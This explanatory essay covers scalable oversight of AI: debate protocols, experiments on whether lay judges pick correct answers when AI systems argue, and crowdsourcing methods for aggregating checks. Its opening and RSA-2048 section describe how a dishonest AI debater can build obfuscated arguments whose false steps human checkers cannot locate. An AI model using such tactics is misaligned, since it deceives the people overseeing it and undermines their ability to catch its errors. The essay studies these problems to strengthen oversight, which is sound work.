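Their recipe starts with any answer, true or false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest person would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater then defends that claim with further claims chosen the same way. After many rounds, a dishonest debater may have collected several false claims that nobody has identified as false, and can use them to support almost anything.

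A mathematical example shows why the opponent can be stuck. RSA-2048 is a very large number that a standard test shows to be composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors, and splits the argument into two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims must be false, but for a suitable X, an opponent who can't factor the number doesn't know which one to attack. If the judge examines a true one, the dishonest debater wins on that claim. Splitting the claims further produces many small statements about ranges of numbers, nearly all of them true.

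This is the strongest objection to factored oversight, because it applies even when every participant is careful. A crowd could examine hundreds of pieces and find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the conclusion is false. Someone who saw the right two claims together could spot the false step in the speed-limit report, but even the AI system that wrote an obfuscated argument may not know where the error is.

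In the RSA example, an honest debater could point out that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number has any. A judge could also distrust any argument that is long and fragile, but this would count against the honest arguments in the physics debates too. Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a final step. A dishonest opponent can always say that such an argument probably has a mistake somewhere, and sometimes that will be reasonable.

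Barnes and Christiano did find a remedy for the related problem of true claims with a misleading implication. In each round, the debaters can also argue over which answer the claims support together. That would give an honest debater a chance to compare accidents and traffic on Mill Road. The remedy doesn't help when nobody knows which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps were wrong.

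A later method does not require the honest debater to find the error. In the older methods, according to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater could with little effort force an honest one to solve a problem that was too hard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the roles. One AI, the prover, divides the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The prover can then dispute one of the probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim, with rewards in every round.

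Suppose the prover offers 50 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 98% probability of being true. The expected number of false claims is then one, so the conclusion doesn't stand. To win, the prover would have to show that some claim deserves a different probability, which it can't do without being able to tell the false claim from the true ones. The obfuscation therefore no longer gives it an advantage.

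The guarantee requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the overall verdict. Many everyday arguments are stable because they rest on several independent reasons. Stability is harder to achieve in a long chain where one bad step ruins the result, as in many mathematical proofs and computer programs. Prover-estimator debate therefore answers the objection for some arguments, but the result concerns idealized debaters and doesn't establish that people could judge the final claims correctly.

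### How many small checks are enough

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes the human's mistakes in its calculation. In its model, a single AI system defends a claim and a person checks it in rounds. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Two numbers describe each check. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly. The execution bound, c, is the lowest chance that the person does it properly. In the worst case, a badly done check always lets a false claim through, so the chance that a false claim passes one round is at most

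1 − c(1 − q).

Over n similar rounds, the bound is this number raised to the power n. A true claim passes all n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer. Adding rounds makes false claims less likely to pass, but also increases the risk of rejecting true ones. These bounds hold even if the AI adapts its answers and the rounds affect one another, as long as q, c and a remain valid throughout.

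The formula's result for the speed-limit report depends heavily on the number of errors. Suppose a participant draws one of the 50 claims at random for each check, does 95% of the checks properly, and always gets the cited passage from the AI. If only one claim lacks support, a proper check misses it 98% of the time. The organizer would need 157 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting the report below 5%. A perfect report would be guaranteed only a 0.03% chance of passing, because the bound counts any careless answer as a possible rejection.

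If the organizer only wants to detect reports with at least ten unsupported claims, 15 checks are enough, and a perfect report has at least a 46% chance of passing. If participants do 99% of their checks properly, 14 checks are enough, and that chance rises to at least 87%. The number of checks needed therefore depends on Barnes and Christiano's distinction between fragile and robust arguments. A few small checks can support a conclusion that survives several errors, but not one that depends on every claim being right.

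Small checks can still be better than one big one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check that a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. A person can multiply A and B in full, which is exact but laborious, or pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. The second method takes much less arithmetic, and a wrong product passes with probability at most one-half.

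They assume that a person who spends the same total effort on multiplying the matrices in full gets the right answer about 94% of the time, so this check could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five short checks lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. The short checks meet the targets of accepting a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time, while the full multiplication misses the first. But if the full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as they assume, it would meet both. They measured none of this in people, and their simulations used AI systems in place of the human checker.

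Their method also requires that each check have a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the AI answers. The organizer can meet this requirement for unsupported sentences by drawing at random from the 50 claims, because that list is complete. There is no complete list of the studies the report should have mentioned, so the organizer can't calculate how many checks would rule out an omission.

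## Can untrained judges pick the right answer when AI systems advise or argue?

In debate and many other oversight schemes, a person makes the final decision, so these schemes depend on how often that person is right. Researchers have measured this in several experiments since 2022. Most give the judge two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Because the assigned answer is wrong half the time, a judge who always believed the adviser would also score 50%.

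### The first experiments, 2022 to 2024

The 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues used a chat model far weaker than current ones. Each question had four possible answers. The model's help raised participants' scores from 57% to 75% on exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the timed reading test. The model alone scored at most 66% and 67%. When the researchers combined four people's assisted answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers, the scores rose to 78% and 86%. But the model's help also made people overconfident. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

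Participants may have done well on the exam questions without being good at judging the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the conversations and found that people were less likely to answer correctly when they had more than one exchange with the model. Perhaps participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works when the person and the model know different things, but it becomes less useful as models learn more. The evidence is only suggestive, since harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

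The first clear success for debate was *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The debaters had the full story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. When people did the arguing, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving people then, and fooled judges in only 13% of the cases where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

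These judges were not typical members of the public. Of the 19 people who took turns debating and judging, 12 were on New York University's debate team and 6 were on the research team.

A year later, AI debaters were good enough to help judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again asked judges about a story they could not read. Human judges scored 60% with only the question, 78% after consultancy and 88% after a debate. Letting them question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. The researchers had recruited 30 judges through a paid platform, trained them, and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and who explained their reasoning well.

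### Why hiding the text helped debate

Hiding a story's text from the judge makes debate look more useful than it may be for advanced AI. The judge lacks a few facts and can't get them alone, but debaters can supply them with genuine quotations, and an honest debater can often refute a lie by quoting one sentence. Someone with no training in mathematics has a different problem when judging a proof, because they can see every line and still can't follow it.

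*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each, using AI judges in place of people. On tasks that hid an article from the judges, they did better after a debate than with the question alone, but no better than when they could read the article. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly.

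Debate still did better than consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In a more realistic version, the consultant chose which answer to defend. Judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not, so they repeated its mistakes. They were better at noticing a wrong choice when a second AI argued against it.

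Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Some oversight tasks have an equivalent. In the speed-limit report, for example, a debater could quote the passage that a claim cites. But a dispute about whether a program's overall design is safe may not depend on any single passage that a layperson could check.

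### Ten topics that few people follow

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used topics that most people know little about instead of hidden texts. They asked 507 people, recruited online, about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life, the idea of organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific claims, with one true and one false claim in each pair.

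Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half held the false belief. Where the groups were uneven, the researchers randomly removed responses to balance them. Participants then chose between two specific claims. In the aircraft example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

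One group then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for one assigned claim. Afterwards, everyone chose again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 people in that group, 19 switched from the wrong claim to the right one and four switched the other way. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among its 80 participants; 16 switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one. But consultancy raised average confidence more (from 57 to 73) than debate did (from 58 to 68).

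The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and below the score expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, and with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

Among people who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the wrong claim after reading a correct argument for the right one. Among those who started with the true belief, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. The researchers also tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge a different claim on the same topic. Those participants scored 58.4%, which was not clearly better than guessing.

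At 57.6% accuracy, individual judges would get about 424 of every 1,000 claims wrong, which is far too many for oversight. AI judges also knew far more about these topics to begin with. GPT-5.2 chose the right claim 84.9% of the time without reading any debate. A crowd like this one would add little to an AI reviewer on such questions, so the experiment is more useful as a measure of how people respond to AI arguments. The claims were also fairly simple, and the researchers wrote them without having specialists check them.

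### Votes and discussion

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether groups judge better than individuals. They took people from three of their experiments who had read the same debate and sorted them into 72 artificial groups of three. Counting each group's answers as votes, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, 47 compared with 45.

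Most of the improvement came from the debate, with a smaller part from voting. In the three experiments that supplied the group members, about 58.6% of individual verdicts were right after the debate. If three people are each right with probability p and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.586, this gives about 63%, close to what the groups achieved. By the same reasoning, it would take roughly 90 people to reach 95%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every debate is equally hard and that no false argument misleads most of its readers.

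In another experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in an online chat. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes, with a researcher as neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Of the 127 people, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. When each person talked with two AI systems instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be chance.

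Discussion might have helped more if participants had known different things. They had all just read the same debate about an unfamiliar subject, so they had little new information to share. A group discussing supersonic aircraft might have done better if one member had worked in aviation, but the study can't show this. Its groups were also too small and met too briefly to rule out a benefit from longer discussions. Still, the study provides no evidence that an oversight project should hold discussions rather than collect independent votes.

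### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A project can accept the verdicts that judges feel sure about and send the rest to an expert. This works only if judges are right more often when they feel confident, which they were in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it with other people, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy to 74.0%. Raising the cutoff to 85 brought accuracy to 75.0% but kept just 27.6% of the verdicts.

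With the higher cutoff, a project that collected one verdict on each of 1,000 claims would accept 276 verdicts, about 69 of them wrong, and leave the other 724 claims to experts. Confident verdicts also tend to come from questions that people find easy, so the filter saves the least work on the questions that most need oversight.

The same method worked much better in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Those judges had better reasons to feel sure because they were trained and had verified quotations. But judges can be overconfident even with quotations. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

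### Judges with strong opinions

People already have opinions about many of the subjects on which they might check an AI. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied how such people judge claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o argued and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

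Both groups' accuracy rose by about seven points after a debate. A single consultant was riskier, especially for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%. In the 140 sessions where a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of judges still had the right answer at the end. Consultants who were right persuaded more people, though, changing the minds of 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong.

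The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancies with a single adviser (0.335).

Screened, paid laypeople scored 70% in this study. AI judges scored about the same by default (69.8%) and higher (78.5%) when the researchers gave them personas, written descriptions of a person's background and views on COVID-19. These results don't show that AI judges should replace people, since an AI judge may share blind spots with the AI it is checking.

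Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that aspects of presentation unrelated to correctness also moved lay judges' verdicts by about nine percentage points.

### When people expect the AI to be right

In consultancy experiments, judges know the adviser may have been told to argue for the wrong answer, whereas people who check a commercial AI system usually expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues recreated the second situation by telling participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people speak. The AI answered three out of four questions correctly, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 75%.

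In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four questions each. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after chatting with the AI, significantly lower than they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Before the chat, half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made them less inclined to follow the AI, and they did better on the questions it got wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no clear benefit.

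The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 also wrote. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking.

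The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people who confirmed a few of them may have trusted the conclusion more. The freelancers who were offered $15 for every correct answer showed the same pattern.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them reached 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw one. With only ten people, this could be luck, but it suggests that seeing an AI's answer may make a good researcher less accurate. An oversight project could ask participants for their own view first, or show them a claim without revealing which answer the AI prefers. A debate can also hide the AI's preference, because each side has an advocate.

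Overall accuracy becomes less informative as AI systems improve. If a system is right 99% of the time, a judge who approves every answer will score 99% and catch no errors. Experiments with strong systems need separate counts of errors caught and false alarms.

### What an untested game might change

The main results from two-answer experiments with debates look like this:

| Experiment | Judges | Before any help | After one adviser | After a debate |
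|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Mostly university debaters and researchers | Not tested separately | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same pool | Not tested separately | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected workers | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people selected for their views | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants, one debate or consultancy each | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

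Accuracy was lowest when the judges were most like an open crowd. The questions and debaters also changed between studies, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the judges. Debate beat consultancy in every row except the one with GPT-4 in 2023.

None of these experiments tested a game. The participants were paid or were part of the research project, so they didn't have to enjoy the task enough to come back. In Carro and colleagues' study, each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice. The early DARPA games lost most of their players before the useful work began, and a project that asks volunteers to read technical arguments could easily have the same problem.

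Michael and colleagues came closest to a game. They ranked judges on a leaderboard by their average score, which for each debate was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Answering "50%" at once scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores about −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, before any charge for extra rounds. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by stating their real confidence, so bluffing doesn't pay.

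The average score was −0.89 for debates between people. In the other three conditions it was between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than answering "50%" immediately, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds. Every judge used the same leaderboard and received the same hourly pay whatever their score, so the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone more careful.

There is little evidence yet that practice or rewards would make ordinary judges much better. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each of 100 questions, yet accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% from the first half to the second. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no measurable difference. Both tests were far shorter than the years some Foldit players have spent on their game, and Bowman and colleagues' test had only eight participants.

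A game might help more by finding people who are already good at judging. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. Some of that could be luck, since the researchers picked the best judges after seeing the results. A project would have to test such people again on new questions with known answers to find out whether they stay ahead.

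## How can answers be checked when nobody knows the truth?

An organizer can find out who is reliable by including some questions with known answers. These gold questions look like the others, so participants can't tell which answers will be scored. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018) describes how reCAPTCHA, a test websites used to block automated programs, relied on this idea. Visitors typed two distorted words from scanned text. The system had the correct reading of one word and used it to decide whether to let the visitor in. The visitor's reading of the other word helped digitize old books.

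Someone has to know the answers to gold questions, which is difficult when the AI's work is too advanced for any available expert to check. An organizer can still plant errors in work that a proof checker or experts have already confirmed. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones an AI system makes on its own, so catching them wouldn't guarantee catching the AI's own errors.

A few gold questions also measure accuracy only roughly. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 right has scored 90%, but their true accuracy could plausibly range from about 70% to 97%.

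### A medical labeling game

Centaur Labs runs DiagnosUs, an app in which people compete for small cash prizes by labeling medical images and recordings. According to *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI* (Winn, 2023), about half of the app's users are medical students, and most of the rest are doctors, nurses and other medical professionals.

*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested the app on short lung ultrasound videos. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks that are a sign of congestion, and labeled each clip as having none, separate streaks or merged ones. Six experts first labeled 393 clips, which took each of them 1.7 hours on average. The researchers used 195 of these clips as gold questions and kept the other 198 to test the crowd.

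Each user's score was the share of their last 50 scored clips that they had labeled correctly. An answer counted toward a clip's label only if the user's score was at least 80% when they gave it, and new users had to answer 25 scored clips before they could qualify. Of the 426 people who took part, 114 qualified at some point, and they supplied the 34,363 answers that counted, about a third of all answers. The prizes cost $1,100, or about 46 cents per clip, excluding the experts' time and the cost of running the app.

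The crowd's labels matched the experts' majority on 87.9% of the test clips, compared with 85.0% for the average expert, a difference that could be chance. The comparison favored the experts, because each had cast one of the six votes that defined the right answer. When the researchers left out each expert's own vote, the experts' average fell to 80.8% and the crowd scored 87.4%. But on the 36 clips with separate streaks, the crowd was right only 50% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the experts, though with so few clips this gap could also be chance. The crowd did best on clips with nothing to find, which is worrying because overseeing AI requires people to find subtle flaws.

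The 80% threshold reliably keeps out people who guess, but it is less effective against people whose accuracy is slightly below it. Someone with a true accuracy of 75% would have about a 26% chance of scoring at least 80% on any given set of 50 clips.

DiagnosUs also turned some of the crowd's answers into scored questions. When one label for a new clip was three votes ahead, or the clip had received 15 answers, the leading label became the official answer, which the app then used to score and train other users. This saves experts' time, but if the first qualified users share a mistake, the app will teach it to later users and mark down anyone who disagrees.

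Measuring performance can identify skilled people whose credentials wouldn't suggest it. In 2021, about 50 epilepsy specialists at a conference, each with more than ten years' experience, took part in a DiagnosUs contest on recordings of brain activity. Winn reports that two medical students in Ghana beat all of them, and that the best specialist came ninth. This is only one contest, though, and the winners were medical students. In the ultrasound study, 53% of the users whose answers counted had medical experience. The app therefore provides good evidence that testing can identify capable people, but weaker evidence about what a crowd with no relevant background can do.

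### How many votes are enough

Redundancy means giving the same piece to several people and combining their answers. Suppose an organizer divides an AI's report into 50 yes-or-no questions, and each participant answers any one of them correctly 90% of the time. With one answer per question, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Majority votes help a great deal if people's mistakes are unrelated:

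| Answers per question | Total answers | Chance that all 50 results are right | The same chance if 5% of questions mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 150 | 24% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 250 | 65% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 450 | 96% | 7.4% |

In the last column, each question has a 5% chance of misleading everyone who sees it. The chance that none of the 50 questions misleads everyone is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so adding more votes cannot raise the result above that.

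An organizer can get by with far fewer votes by collecting extra ones only where people disagree. If participants are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the odds that the leading answer is right are (p/(1 − p)) to the power of its lead, where p is each person's accuracy. With p = 0.9, a lead of three votes gives odds of 729 to 1. Collecting votes on each question until one answer leads by four would take about 250 votes in total, and all 50 results would be right about 99% of the time. That is more reliable than a fixed nine votes per question and takes little more than half as many votes. Like the table's third column, this estimate assumes that mistakes are unrelated.

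The general result behind these numbers is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) sets out its assumptions. Voters choose independently between two answers, and each has the same probability, above one-half, of being right. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. Later versions allow voters to differ in skill, as long as their average accuracy is above one-half.

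In practice, independence is usually the assumption that fails. Participants read the same instructions, have similar gaps in knowledge and find the same wrong arguments convincing. The ultrasound study used an average of 41 qualified answers per test clip. If users with 80% accuracy had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time, far above the 87.9% that Duggan and colleagues measured. Some of the difference may come from errors in the experts' labels, since all six experts agreed on only about half of the test clips.

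Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is left when errors are correlated. If n people vote and r is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is 0, every vote counts in full, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same mistakes and the group counts as one vote. In the example where 5% of the questions mislead everyone, r is about 0.31. Nine votes count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.31), or about 2.6, and an unlimited number of votes would count as only 1/r, or about 3.2.

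*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes averages of people's errors, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. In the same example, a majority vote of nine people gets about 95% of the questions right, compared with 85.5% for one person. An organizer who needs all 50 answers to be right would still nearly always fail.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes people's answers were worth when they judged how short pieces of text relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Ten people's answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the data set, while nine AI models' answers were worth only 2.2 to 2.5. The human figures imply that even an unlimited number of people would be worth only about 6 to 12 votes. These figures may be too high,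 because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth, so any mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer.

Correlated errors also make it harder to interpret agreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be on each side in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost always right. A few dissenting votes are therefore normal even when advisers are accurate and independent. Unanimity may be a worse sign than a split if everyone relied on the same source.

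### Giving accurate people more weight

A simple majority vote gives a careless participant as much influence as a careful one. If people make mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for the vote of someone who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first person's vote outweighs the votes of five people like the second.

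An organizer can use gold questions to estimate these accuracies. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that can do it from the participants' answers alone. As Vaughan describes it, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. Work out the most likely answer to each question again, giving more weight to people who seem accurate.
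4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The other two outvote Ana on 10 questions, Ben on 40 and Cal on 40, and all three agree on the remaining 10. Step 2 estimates Ana's accuracy at 90% and the others' at 60%. In step 3, Ana's weight of 2.20 is greater than Ben and Cal's combined 0.81, so her answers replace theirs on the 10 questions where they outvoted her. When step 2 is repeated, Ana matches all the provisional answers and the others match half, no better than coin flips would. The answers no longer change, and the method in effect uses Ana's answers and ignores Ben's and Cal's.

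But suppose that Ben and Cal copy all their answers from the same unreliable source. They always agree, so they win every vote, and the method rates them both as perfect. Ana looks inaccurate whenever she disagrees with them, even if she is right. Without gold questions, the method can't distinguish people who agree because they are right from people who agree for some other reason. In Kohli's tests on AI models, whose errors were highly correlated, this method and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

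The full method estimates each person's error rates separately for each true answer. If someone reports flaws almost everywhere, the method can then give little weight to their "flawed" and a lot to their rare "sound".

If people share a bias in a known direction, gold questions can correct much of it. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), DiagnosUs users looked for blast cells, a type of white blood cell that can be a sign of leukemia. Individuals gave the right yes-or-no answer 69.8% of the time. The majority vote of about 62 people was right on only 88% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, it would have been right on more than 99.9%. Most errors were false alarms. The researchers suspect that people with medical training would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer.

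Another group of users stated how likely each cell was to be a blast cell, and these answers were also about 88% accurate when combined. The researchers then used each person's gold images to find a correction for that person. If p is the probability the person stated, the corrected probability f satisfies

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β.

The number α corrects for overconfidence or underconfidence, and β corrects for a tendency to favor one answer. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 80% becomes about 67%. After this correction, the combined answers were right on 96.7% of the images, although individuals were no more accurate than before.

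In Epping and colleagues' other experiment, with 360 less experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, six gold images per person gave most of the benefit of ten. This method can improve a crowd's answers with few gold questions, but it only corrects habits that show up in those questions. It can't correct a false belief that leads everyone to the same wrong answer on one particular question.

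### The cost of false alarms

If most of an AI's work is sound, even fairly accurate participants will make more false reports than true ones. Suppose an argument has 50 steps, one of them flawed, and participants report 90% of flawed steps but also 10% of sound ones. If one participant checks each step, the organizer can expect 0.9 true reports and 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 false ones, or about five false reports for each true one. An expert who checks only the reported steps would read about six instead of 50, and would miss the flaw one time in ten.

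The ratio gets worse as AI systems improve. If only one argument in ten contains a flaw, the organizer will receive about 55 false reports for each true one. The expert still reads far fewer steps than without the crowd, but may start to ignore the reports because almost all of them are wrong.

With three votes per step, the original example produces about 1.4 false reports for each true one, and with nine votes it produces almost no false ones. But some correct steps look wrong to nearly everyone, as surprising results in mathematics often do. If 5% of the correct steps are like this, about 2.5 false reports per argument will remain no matter how many people vote.

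The blood cell study shows how large this effect can be. The crowd's majority correctly identified 98.3% of the blast cells but also labeled 22% of the other cells as blast cells. About half of the images showed blast cells. If only one in 50 did and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 11 false alarms for each blast cell found. Epping and colleagues' correction would reduce that to about three.

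But error rates may change, because people adjust to how often they find something. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, studied DiagnosUs users who judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up 50% of some 80-image sets and 20% of others. When users saw the correct answer after each image, they were more reluctant to report melanoma in the sets where it was rarer, and they missed more cases. This caution carried over to the next set, however long they waited before starting it. Without feedback, a set had no significant effect on the next one.

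Adding extra targets can cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment that added fake tumors to a simulated cancer screening task. Participants found more of the targets, but the false alarm rate almost tripled to 20%, which the researchers considered too high for real screening.

An oversight game would face the same difficulty in choosing its gold questions. If flaws were as rare in the gold questions as in real work, say one in 500, 1,000 gold questions would contain only about two flaws, and the organizer would learn almost nothing about who can find them. But if half the gold questions contained flaws, participants would learn to expect them and might report flaws in a lot of sound work. Epping and colleagues' correction might remove some of this bias, though they tested it only when blast cells were about as common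 in the gold-question images as in the real task.

### Scoring people without an answer key

A game also needs a way to award points on questions that nobody can answer with certainty. The ESP Game paired strangers at random, gave them no way to talk, and rewarded them when they agreed on a word for a picture. Once enough pairs had agreed on a word, it became off-limits for that picture, and later pairs had to find another.

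Rewarding agreement discourages people from sharing unusual knowledge. A player who recognizes a rare breed of dog will probably score more by typing "dog". In an oversight game, the same rule could discourage people from reporting the flaws that the organizer wants to find. Suppose again that one step in 50 is flawed, that people judge 90% of steps correctly, and that two people earn $1 each if their answers match. Someone who judges a step to be flawed may well be mistaken, because flaws are rare. Their partner will say "flawed" only about 22% of the time, so they will earn more on average by saying "sound", against their own judgment.

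Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to make honesty pay by comparing participants' answers. Many of these rules reward answers that are surprisingly common, meaning more common than one would expect. An early and well-known example is the Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioral economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Participants give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

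ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Participants also earn points for accurate predictions. If 30% of people call a step flawed but the average prediction was 15%, "flawed" earns ln 2, or about 0.69. "Sound" has a share of 70%, and if the average prediction for it was 85%, it earns about −0.19. So a minority can outscore the majority. The idea is that people who see a flaw expect others to see it too, while people who miss it predict that hardly anyone will report one. Honest answers then tend to be more common than the average prediction. The method requires many participants who reason about one another in this way, and it gives every player a second question to answer.

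Vaughan describes a simpler rule that needs no predictions. It compares a person's answer with that of one other person chosen at random. If the answers match, the person earns 1/f, where f is how often other participants give that answer across all questions. In the example with one flaw in 50 steps, honest participants say "flawed" 11.6% of the time, so a matching report of a flaw earns about $8.60. If others are honest, a person who believes a step is flawed can expect to earn $1.93 by saying so and $0.88 by saying "sound", so honesty is now the better choice.

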